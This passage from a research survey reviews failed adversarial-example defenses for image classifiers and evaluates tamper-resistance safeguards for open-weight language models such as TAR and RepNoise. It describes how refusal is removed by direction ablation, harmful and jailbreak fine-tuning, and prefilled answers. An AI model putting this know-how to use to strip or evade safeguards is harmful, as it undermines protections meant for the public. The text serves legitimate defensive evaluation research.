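Both accounts can explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to networks learning the same brittle features from similar data. Among five network designs, those that learned more from the relabeled images were fooled more often by attacks made for the original network. Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to features overlapping in similar ways in different networks. In their small networks, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% when correlations in the data made separately trained networks arrange their features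 alike. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn useful patterns from the relabeled images because attacks activate overlapping combinations of useful features. The relabeling experiment therefore cannot show which account is right.

### What each account predicts for refusal

On the brittle-feature account, refusal is brittle if it depends on cues that predicted harm during training but are easy to alter, such as a typical phrasing. The remedy is to train on examples where those cues change but the harm remains. Adding dimensions would not help by itself, because a hundred directions that each detect a different feature of the phrasing could all fail after one rewording, while a single direction that tracked harm itself would keep working. This account therefore doesn't support the claim that a robust safeguard needs many dimensions. The safeguard may still need more capacity, because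 recognizing harm in any wording may take more computation, just as adversarial training on digits needed wider networks.

On the superposition account, refusal is brittle if its features share dimensions with many others. A prompt could then activate many unrelated features that each shift the refusal reading slightly. More dimensions would help only by giving all the model's features more room. A single refusal direction perpendicular to every other feature would have no interference from them, and spreading refusal over a hundred directions in a crowded space would leave less room for everything else. The account therefore supports a larger or less crowded representation, not a safeguard of higher rank. A larger model may not be less crowded, however, because Stevinson and colleagues expect the number of stored features to grow with the model.

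Both predictions concern attacks on the input. Against direction ablation, overlap helps protect refusal, because removing a refusal direction that overlaps with a useful feature also weakens that feature. If the two have a cosine of 0.3, ablation lowers the useful feature's strength along its own direction from 1 to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If they are perpendicular, the useful feature loses nothing. Separating refusal from useful features would therefore protect it from prompts, but would also let an attacker delete it with less damage to those features.

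General crowding would not protect much against deletion either. If features are spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions, removing any one direction reduces the average feature's reading by only 1/2,048, however many features there are. For ablation to damage abilities that an attacker wants to keep, refusal would have to overlap heavily with those particular abilities. Arditi and colleagues measured small losses on general tests after removing refusal directions, which suggests that those directions had few such overlaps.

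All the experiments in this section used toy networks or image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that their findings also apply to large language models, which have many more features to represent than dimensions. Llama 3 8B, for example, has activations of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. The nearest evidence on refusal is the string of text that stopped one small chat model from refusing by reducing activation along the refusal direction. That result fits both accounts, because the string could have altered a cue that refusal depended on or activated many features that overlapped with the refusal direction. An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by changing how crowded the model's representation is while keeping the refusal training data the same.

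## The record of classifier defenses that failed

Many published robustness figures for image classifiers were far too high. Between 2017 and 2020, three audits retested 32 defenses and detection methods, and only two kept their claimed robustness. The audits used adaptive evaluation, in which the tester studies a particular defense and designs an attack for it. Several of the failed defenses spread a classifier's decision over more dimensions, which is also the approach recommended in the claim about safeguards.

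### Ten ways to detect an attack

By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, so some researchers tried to detect and reject these images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject. They mostly measured how often each method caught an attack and how much an attacker had to change an image to fool both the classifier and the detector.

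Six of the ten detection methods did much worse than their inventors had reported, even when the attacker did not know a detector existed. Against attacks designed for each method, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One method added an extra class, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and trained the network to assign attacked images to it. The new network caught 98.5% of attacks made for the original classifier. But when Carlini and Wagner attacked the new network directly, they fooled it every time, with changes to the images that were on average only 10% larger than those needed to fool the original.

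Another method detected adversarial images by their unusually large values on the last principal components, which are the directions in which a set of images varies least. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to an artifact of the MNIST dataset, whose border pixels are almost always exactly zero in clean images and slightly above zero in attacked ones. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged, and the difference did not appear at all on CIFAR10.

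A related defense reduced the number of input dimensions, so that an attacker could use only the first few principal components. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 networks that kept between 9 and 784 components. The most robust one kept 25, and fooling it took changes nearly three times as large as fooling the one that kept all 784. It was still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network, and the same projection gave a convolutional network no protection. Awasthi and colleagues later obtained better guarantees from a similar projection, but they combined it with randomized smoothing.

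The most resistant method ran the network many times, switching off random neurons each time, and rejected any picture whose predictions varied too much. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then designed an attack to fool many random versions of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR10 it needed changes about five times as large as before, though people still could not see them. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have greatly overrated the defense.

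### Gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were presented as robust against an attacker with full access to the network but had no proof of robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

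Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how the error responds to a small change in each pixel. Suppose a classifier's lead for the correct label is 1 − 20x, where x is how far the attacker has moved the image in a harmful direction. The label changes once x exceeds 0.05. If a defense rounds x to the nearest 0.01, the lead changes only in jumps and its slope is zero everywhere else, so an attack that follows the slope never starts moving. But the lead at x = 0.06 is still −0.2, so the defense has hidden the misclassification from this attack without removing it.

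Athalye and colleagues call this an obfuscated gradient when the defense's design causes it, and they describe three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a step such as rounding or because of numerical errors. An attacker can run the defense unchanged but calculate the slope from a smooth approximation, such as 1 − 20x without the rounding. Stochastic gradients differ from run to run because the defense makes random choices, but an attacker can average over many runs to find a useful direction. Vanishing or exploding gradients can occur in a long chain of calculations. If each of 100 steps halves the slope, almost nothing remains at the end. An attacker can replace the chain with an approximation or search only among images that the chain leaves unchanged.

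These are four of the seven defenses, with robust accuracy as their inventors reported it and after the retest:

| Defense | Form of gradient masking | Claimed | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding or compressing the picture before classifying it, ImageNet | Shattered, and stochastic in some versions | Over 60% | 0% |
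| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture toward a more probable one, CIFAR10 | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

In the retest, accuracy fell to 0% for a defense that randomly switches off neurons and to 5% for a detector that measures the distances between an input and its neighbors. Defense-GAN, which replaces each image of a digit with a similar one from an image generator, kept 55% accuracy and was the only one of the seven defenses that Athalye and colleagues defeated only partially.

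Thermometer encoding is relevant to the question of dimension because it gives each pixel a longer code. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to stop the network from behaving like a weighted sum, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had blamed for adversarial examples. The original results suggested that the reported 80% accuracy was too high, since images made to fool a different network lowered accuracy to 67%. In the retest, the encoding alone provided no protection, and combining it with adversarial training gave lower accuracy than the 47% achieved by adversarial training alone.

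### Warning signs and a counterexample

To help researchers notice gradient masking, Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack works better than a many-step attack.
- An attacker who cannot see inside the network does better than one who can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails.
- Random changes within the perturbation budget find errors that the gradient attack misses.
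- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

None of these signs could appear if the attack were working as well as it could. For example, an attacker who can see inside a network can ignore what they see, so they should do at least as well as one who can't. The signs therefore show that a test is too weak, but a test can be too weak without producing any of them. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case.

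Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a test that a defense could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a defense that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much noise to add. Its inventors reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues added it to a 50-layer ResNet, trained the network adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked it with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. In one version, the noise raised robust accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6% under a ten-step attack. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise at each step, robust accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise.

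They found the same pattern with other placements of the noise and with a vision transformer. They recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but caution that even this may miss some cases. A checklist based on past failures can't rule out new kinds of failure.

### Thirteen defenses with better tests

The share of defenses that their inventors tested with adaptive attacks rose from nearly zero in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested the robustness of thirteen newer defenses from three leading conferences. They chose each defense to illustrate a different idea and reported every result. They weakened all thirteen using only techniques that were already well known.

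Six of the results show how varied the problems were. All are for CIFAR10 with changes of up to about 8/255 per pixel, except that the diverse ensemble had a budget of 0.01:

| Defense | Claimed | Retested | Main weakness of the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tiny changes made the output jump, so the gradient at one point was misleading |
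| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Numerical errors spoiled the gradient |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | The attack took only 10 steps |
| Mixup inference, which blends each picture with others | About 57% | 43.9% | The attack averaged the results of failed attacks, not the gradients |
| ME-Net with adversarial training, which drops pixels and fills them in | 50% | 32% | The attack did not average over the random choice of pixels |
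| Adversarially trained detectors, one per class | 55% | 37% | The attack pursued a goal that did not guarantee an error |

Tramèr and colleagues expected the last defense to survive. It was simple, showed no sign of gradient masking and came with a carefully designed adaptive attack. But that attack was designed only to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. It could do this by raising every class's score equally, which would leave the predicted label unchanged. The retest used an attack that targeted one wrong class at a time, to push its score above all the others.

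The inventors of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results. Many had tested their defenses with an attack that defeated an earlier defense, without adapting it enough to their own. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can solve this problem, because for any attack someone can build a fragile defense that stops it. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that Bartoldson and colleagues used, had already been run on four of the thirteen defenses. It only partly defeated two that the new attacks defeated completely.

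The three audits chose their defenses differently, which affects how far their failure rates apply elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner took the earliest papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues took every defense at one conference that met their criteria, so neither audit picked only easy targets. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses as teaching examples, so theirs is not a random sample. Their results include partial failures, and they say that some of the ideas behind the defenses might still improve robustness. The record therefore shows that inventors' own robustness figures are weak evidence, but not that every new defense is worthless.

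### Codes, ensembles and many directions

Error-correcting codes are the clearest attempt to protect a decision by spreading it over many outputs. An ordinary classifier has one output per class, but this defense gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones, trains a separate classifier to predict each digit, and chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the combined outputs. If every pair of codewords differed in at least 7 of 15 positions, the system would give the right answer even if an attacker flipped any three digits. The hope was that an image altered to fool one classifier would not fool the others.

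In its original evaluation, the defense kept nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.5. That should have been a warning, because such an attacker can turn every picture the same gray. Tramèr and colleagues found that the implementation applied exponentials and logarithms that should have canceled but caused numerical errors instead. They removed these steps and gave their attack a more suitable objective, which lowered accuracy from 57% to below 20%. Aiming at each wrong class in turn and restarting the attack several times brought it below 5%. An error-correcting code can correct only a limited number of errors, and an attacker who sees the whole system can evidently exceed that limit with one small change to a picture that misleads many of the classifiers at once.

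The diverse ensemble combined several networks trained to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes. Each network's probabilities for these classes form a vector, and training rewarded the ensemble when the vectors, scaled to length one, spanned a large volume. With two networks, the volume is an area, which is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The claimed accuracy was 48.4%.

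This defense looked strong without hiding its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues lowered its accuracy to 26% just by tripling the attack's step size. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack from different starting points lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and moves back toward the original, reduced accuracy to zero. The networks' wrong answers may have been diverse, but a single change to a picture could still exploit the networks' weaknesses.

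A third ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that stored numbers at different levels of precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the networks' predictions and attacked the average, which lowered accuracy to 1.5%. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already reported that combinations of detectors were not much harder to defeat than their individual parts.

Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, instead spread the network's sensitivity over its inputs. They reasoned that a network is fragile if changing only a few pixels can fool it. Their network was Bayesian: training produces a probability distribution for each weight, and each run draws new weights. They added penalties that encouraged the output to depend about equally on all pixels and the gradients of different draws to point in different directions. They generated no attacks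 during training, but report better robustness on CIFAR10 than an earlier Bayesian defense that used adversarial training.

Spreading a classifier's sensitivity across more of the image does not by itself make it more robust. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with a weight vector of length 1. If all the weight is on one number, an attacker who can change every number by ε can shift the score by ε. If the weight is spread evenly, the same attacker can shift the score by 55.4ε, because the small effects add up. Spreading the weight helps against an attacker who can change only a few pixels, but it makes the classifier more vulnerable to one who can change every pixel slightly, unless the total sensitivity also falls.

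The randomness could provide real protection. If 16 draws had perpendicular gradients of equal length, the gradient of their average would be a quarter as long as each draw's. But disagreement between draws would also weaken an attack that follows the gradient of a single draw, so a test has to average over many draws to tell robustness from gradient masking. Bender and colleagues' defense was not among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues retested.

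These results are a reason to doubt that extra dimensions alone will protect a safeguard, though they don't refute the claim that a robust safeguard needs many dimensions. The attacks followed gradients through the whole defense, so they did not depend on the decision being stored in one place. Fine-tuning a language model doesn't depend on that either, but direction ablation does.

### Defenses that survived

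The two defenses that kept their claimed robustness in the 2018 audit both trained on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031. A variant that used attacks made for an earlier network kept about 15% with a budget of 0.015, close to the 16% originally claimed.

Adversarial training is more likely to hold up when retested because it changes the weights of an ordinary network without adding rounding, randomness or any other component that could hide the gradient. The network has also faced a strong attack many times during training, so the reported figure is less likely to depend on a weak final test. Mądry and colleagues had also checked for all five warning signs. However, Athalye and colleagues note that the method was difficult to apply to ImageNet and that training against per-pixel changes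 gives only limited protection against changes measured by another norm.

Adversarial training also accounts for most of the robustness that remained after the 2020 retests. Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy under attack, but its underlying adversarially trained network scored 42.5% alone. The adversarially trained detectors kept 37%, less than full adversarial training achieves. ME-Net was a partial exception, since one version kept 15% without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues think training on incomplete images taught the network somewhat more robust features.

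Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training is strong against the network being trained. k-Winners-Take-All keeps the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output jump unpredictably. Training on attacks that these jumps defeated left a network with 0.16% robust accuracy. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net also made adversarial training less effective. Similarly, a language model trained against weak simulated tampering may learn to resist only that tampering.

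Certified methods avoid this problem because they come with a proof, called a certificate, that no change within a given budget can alter the label of a particular picture. A cleverer attack cannot overturn that proof. Athalye and colleagues left two certified defenses out of their audit. Randomized smoothing, which Awasthi and colleagues used, also provides certificates. If a method cannot certify a picture, a harmful change may or may not exist.

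A certificate covers only the kind and size of change it specifies. A proof of robustness to small pixel changes does not cover rotated images or edits to the weights. Chen and colleagues' bound for language models does cover changes to the weights, but only changes smaller than those made by actual fine-tuning.

### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

Nicholas Carlini, who worked on all three audits, described this history in a talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on a problem that any five-year-old can solve. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR10 had risen steadily until about 2020, then leveled off over the next four years. The scaling results fit this account, since Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 record was only three percentage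 points above the previous one.

Carlini also demonstrated an attack on a defense from a recent leading computer security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on clean images. An attack should lower accuracy, but the defenders' own attack raised it to about 100% on the images tested. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%. He acknowledged that a single example might be unrepresentative, so he also showed the record of the best defenses.

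Carlini expects defenses to be harder to evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier has a clear goal, the correct label, and an attacker can follow the gradient toward an error. It is much harder to write a formula for whether an answer gives usable instructions for building a bomb. Prompts also consist of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot adjust them smoothly. Asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, Carlini agreed that it might, because an attacker chooses each token from a limited vocabulary but can vary about a million numbers in an image. However, he worried that nobody would know whether a defense worked. He said he could judge an image defense in two days, but he didn't think anyone could do that for a language model.

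Tampering with weights avoids part of this difficulty. Weights are continuous, like pixels, and fine-tuning adjusts them by gradient descent, so a tester does not have to search over separate tokens. The tester still has to define a harmful answer and choose among many training settings, and a poor choice of any setting could make an attack look weaker than it is. The attack must also suit the defense. Rosati and colleagues showed in their 2026 work on SpecDef that a defense can stop ordinary fine-tuning but not an attacker who knows how the defense works.

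Researchers in the two fields also disagree about whether increasing the resources an attack requires counts as a defense. Athalye and colleagues say that a classifier that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Tamper-resistance researchers often do count it, by considering only attackers with limited resources. That can be reasonable, because a safeguard that costs millions of dollars to remove would stop many people. But attackers share what they learn, and once one of them has removed a safeguard, they can publish the altered model for everyone else to use.

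## Tests of safeguards against changes to a model's weights

Adversarial training held up best in the audits of image classifiers. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted it to protect language models against fine-tuning, in a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Representation noising, another method from 2024, is meant to erase information about harmful content from a model's activations. Both methods did well in their inventors' tests but much worse when other researchers repeated those tests with small changes.

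### Training against simulated attacks

TAR begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. To restrict dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues created this safeguard by training the model's activations on text about that knowledge toward fixed random vectors, one for each token. This hid the knowledge in normal use, but fine-tuning could bring it back.

The main training then runs one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for up to 64 steps. The outer loop measures how well the safeguard survived in the copy and adjusts the original model so that it would survive better. The objective is

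min over θ of λ₁ · average over attacks a in A of [ L_TR(a(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, A is the set of attacks used in training, and a(θ) is the weights after attack a. L_TR is low when the safeguard survives. L_retain, which keeps the model useful, is the model's prediction error on harmless text plus the squared distance between its activations on that text and its activations on the same text before the loop began. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals.

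| | Adversarial training of a classifier | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The image | The weights |
| Limit on the attacker | A perturbation budget | The attacks in the set A, of up to 64 steps |
| Attacks that count | The worst change to each image | The average over sampled attacks |
| Attacker's goal | Raise the loss that the defender lowers | Learn to predict dangerous text |
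| Defender's goal | Give the right label despite the attack | Keep predictions of dangerous text uninformative after the attack |
| Protection of ordinary ability | No separate term | L_retain |

Good average performance across attacks is a weaker goal for a safeguard than good worst-case performance, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. A safeguard that stops nine attacks out of ten has a good average, but an attacker can still defeat it with the tenth.

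TAR also simplifies the outer loop by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the attacked copy requires tracing the change through every step of fine-tuning, which takes too much computation for a large model. Adversarial training also holds each attack fixed while it updates the model, but there the simplification is exact if the attack is the one that most increases the loss the defender is lowering. TAR's simulated attacker optimizes a different loss from the defender's, so the simplification is only an approximation.

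The results depended heavily on the choice of tamper-resistance loss, L_TR. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for raising the attacker's prediction error, it learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the error was low again in later steps. They switched to rewarding high entropy, which means spreading predictions evenly over many tokens. An even spread over N tokens has an entropy of log N, about 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any step.

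They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons. Guessing gives 25%. The last column averages the results of up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long:

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
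| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Four methods other than TAR ended between 61% and 66% on biosecurity. But TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points before any attack. It also helped less with refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against ordinary refusal training.

TAR's robustness depended on which attacks it was trained against. When Tamirisa and colleagues left one two-stage attack out of training, accuracy on biosecurity after that attack rose from 29.7% to 58.7%, and the average over all attacks rose from 35.2% to 44.9%. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps to as many as 64 made the protection last longer. Some attacks that used unusual learning rates or trained only a small number of added weights still succeeded. Tamirisa and colleagues see this as a sign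 that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time. But attackers can keep looking for new weaknesses after release. AntiDote, a related method from Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, trains the model against a second network that learns to generate harmful weight changes.

### Turning harmful representations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and merely routes around them. Their method, RepNoise, tries to destroy the information that a model would need to produce harmful text. Its loss has three terms:

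L = L_harmless + α · D_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless is the prediction error on harmless text, which training keeps low. L_harmful is the prediction error on harmful answers, which training raises because the term has a minus sign. D_noise measures how far the distribution of the model's activations on harmful text is from Gaussian noise at each layer. The constants α and β set the weight of each term.

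Raising L_harmful alone could leave the early layers intact and change only how the last few layers use their output. The noise term is meant to prevent this. If the activations were noise unrelated to the text, later layers could not recover its content.

This reasoning has a gap, though. A network that makes no random choices always produces the same activations for the same text, so training can only make the activations look like noise when taken together over many texts. Such activations could still identify each text, just as an encrypted message can look random and still contain everything its sender wrote.

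Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the unprotected model's answers rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, it stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. With a version of RepNoise that lacked the noise term, it reached between 0.26 and 0.77. General test scores fell by no more than two points out of 100.

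RepNoise's protection depended on changes in many layers. When Rosati and colleagues kept the first ten or so of the model's 32 layers fixed during RepNoise training, harmful fine-tuning raised the score to 0.72 or more, about as high as with no protection. Keeping the last twelve fixed made almost no difference. They conclude that an effective defense must be deep, but depth across layers does not imply that the safeguard uses many directions within a layer. In the one layer they plotted, activations on harmful text spread less along the two strongest directions after RepNoise than before.

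They also acknowledged that higher learning rates and more data could still defeat RepNoise, and so could harmful questions from a different dataset.

### Small changes to the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the released RepNoise and TAR models. Nicholas Carlini, from the classifier audits, was one of the team. They mostly kept to the kinds of attack that each method claimed to resist and changed small details:

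| Change to the test | RepNoise | TAR, biosecurity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat each attack five times with the training data in a different order | At two of three learning rates, the most successful run was about as harmful as with no safeguard | The most successful run exceeded 60% in all three settings. The original results were about 25% in two and 45% in one |
| Use standard training software | Attacks succeeded more consistently | Attacks were generally more stable |
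| Adjust the training schedule slightly | Not part of the comparison | Attacks consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Put the questions in the usual chat format, with no fine-tuning | Not part of the comparison | The first released model rose from about 25% to over 45%. The second did not |

The original RepNoise test had no randomness, so each result depended on a single order of the training data that happened to favor the defense. In TAR's case, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a software bug had limited the test attacks to data orders already used in the model's training. After fixing the bug, they confirmed that protection varied between runs of 1,000 steps but found it consistent for the first 500. According to Qi and colleagues, the original TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps; the revised paper claims resistance only to attacks of hundreds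 of steps.

The chat-format weakness came from biology text that had slipped into TAR's supposedly harmless training data. Tamirisa and colleagues removed the text and released a second model, which no longer had the weakness but often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, down from 74.4% for the original model. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured usefulness mainly with multiple-choice questions, on which the score fell by only about ten points.

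Averaging across attacks had also made TAR look more robust. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks used the same data with different settings. Only two used a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, which both teams found could break the safeguard. For example, if 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is only 28%.

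Qi and colleagues recommend that developers specify which modifications a safeguard should withstand, design attacks for that particular safeguard, and repeat every attack with different random seeds. Tests should use several measures of safety and usefulness, and results should emphasize the worst case. A limited guarantee can be useful if everyone knows its limits. Qi and colleagues compare such guarantees with the ratings for safes, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

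### Slower recovery and hidden knowledge

TAR's protection resembled gradient masking. In the attacks that TAR had stopped, Qi and colleagues found huge gradients in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which probably caused updates so large that they damaged the model. When the early updates were smaller, the attacker's loss fell smoothly to almost zero. Tamirisa and colleagues had changed their loss to try to avoid this kind of early explosion.

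A steep loss can stop one attacker and help another who uses a different learning rate. Suppose a single weight w starts at 0, the attacker wants it at 1, and the loss is 50(w − 1)². Gradient descent with a learning rate of η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 100η at each step. With η = 0.03 the factor is −2, so the weight overshoots and its distance from the target doubles at each step. With η = 0.01 the factor is 0, so the weight gets from the same starting point to the target in one step.

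Slow fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost its knowledge. A better test is to fine-tune the model on data that lacks the knowledge and check whether the knowledge returns. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. This result conflicts with an earlier report by Rosati and colleagues that RepNoise could withstand such attacks. A TAR model recovered most of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions after fine-tuning on text that TAR's developers had chosen as material the model should keep. If that text contained none of the missing knowledge, the model must still have had it.

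Training on harmless text should help an attacker recover a model's dangerous knowledge much less than training on dangerous text does. If it works nearly as well, the safeguard is probably hiding the knowledge rather than removing it. Image defenses have a similar warning sign, which is that an attacker who cannot see inside the network does better than one who can.

When slowing attackers counts as a defense, a safeguard should be judged by the least effort a successful attack requires. If one way of fine-tuning takes 5,000 steps and another takes 100, attackers who know about the second need only 100 steps. TAR and RepNoise increased the effort required for particular attacks much more than they increased this minimum. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that protecting against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning would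 also be useful.

Neither team measured how many directions the safeguards used, so the retest can't refute the claim that a robust safeguard must use many directions. It does suggest that spreading a defense over many layers is not enough to make it robust.

### Wider comparisons

Hossain and colleagues have since tested many more models, running nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings to find the most harmful result within their 10% limit on lost ability. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests.

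Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, a kind of harmful fine-tuning, which averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82, or 0.81 when it trained only a small set of added weights. An attack on activations had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even harmless fine-tuning made models somewhat less safe.

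Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with safeguards meant to resist attack. TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general ability test, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Because the 10% limit was relative to that starting point, even a successful attack on TAR produced a much weaker model.

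Hossain and colleagues also themselves applied seven defenses to three models, using the settings from the original papers. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. With four other defenses, the score stayed within 0.04 of the unprotected score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The remaining two destroyed most of the Llama models' general ability, but the score still reached at least 0.70.

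These defenses did better against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned two of the defenses to resist it. One of them, Booster, lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither defense kept the score below 0.82 on any model. A defense can therefore meet its original goal and still fail against an attacker who exceeds the test's limits.

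Larger models were no safer in a preliminary comparison. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions. More detailed and convincing answers score higher, so the larger models may have scored higher partly because they write better. Still, having four to nine times as many parameters did not make refusal withstand fine-tuning. The comparison does not show whether a safeguard designed to resist tampering would benefit more from the extra capacity.

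*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tested eleven models every 100 steps during 500 steps of fine-tuning. At each test, it multiplied the error rate on biosecurity questions by accuracy on general questions, then combined the products into a single score for each model. Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special protection against tampering, scored highest at 0.358. A version of Llama 3 8B trained to behave safely when its activations change scored 0.321, and one that redirects activations on harmful text scored 0.297. The unprotected Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, such small differences may be due to chance. Parameter count had no apparent effect on the ranking.

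TAR came last with 0.145. Over the whole run, its error rate on biosecurity questions was 0.917, but its general accuracy was 0.144. Guessing on four-option questions would give an error rate of 0.75, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer.

If an attack makes a model lose its general ability, whether the safeguard has failed depends on what the safeguard is for. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this loss because a ruined model is of no use to the attacker. Dahlgren and Muhamed count it against the safeguard. But the model trained with TAR had already lost much of its ability before any attack, which would be a problem for every user.

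### Tampering without training

TAR and RepNoise assume that the attacker fine-tunes the model. Someone who has downloaded a model could also change its instructions, write the opening words of its answer, or alter its activations while it runs. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested these attacks on three models: Qwen3.5-9B; a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a safeguard designed to ruin the model if someone fine-tunes it for harm; and SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its original training.

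The attackers used two methods that required no training. One combined malicious instructions with a prepared beginning for the answer, and the other removed the model's representation of refusal. Both substantially increased the share of harmful answers, even in models with safeguards meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning. Image classifiers adversarially trained against changes measured by one norm have a similar weakness to changes measured by another. The paper recommends that developers separately test resistance to attacks on prompts, activations and weights before releasing a model.

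Adding safety measures during pretraining, the first stage of training, may help somewhat. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) applied direction ablation to seven versions of a model, each pretrained with a different combination of safety measures. Versions that relied only on refusal were the most fragile. Versions kept some of their safety if their training also included filtering out unsafe text, rewriting some of it and labeling it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) likewise concludes that safeguards remain vulnerable to simple attacks if the harmful knowledge is still in the model.

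### Leaving the knowledge out

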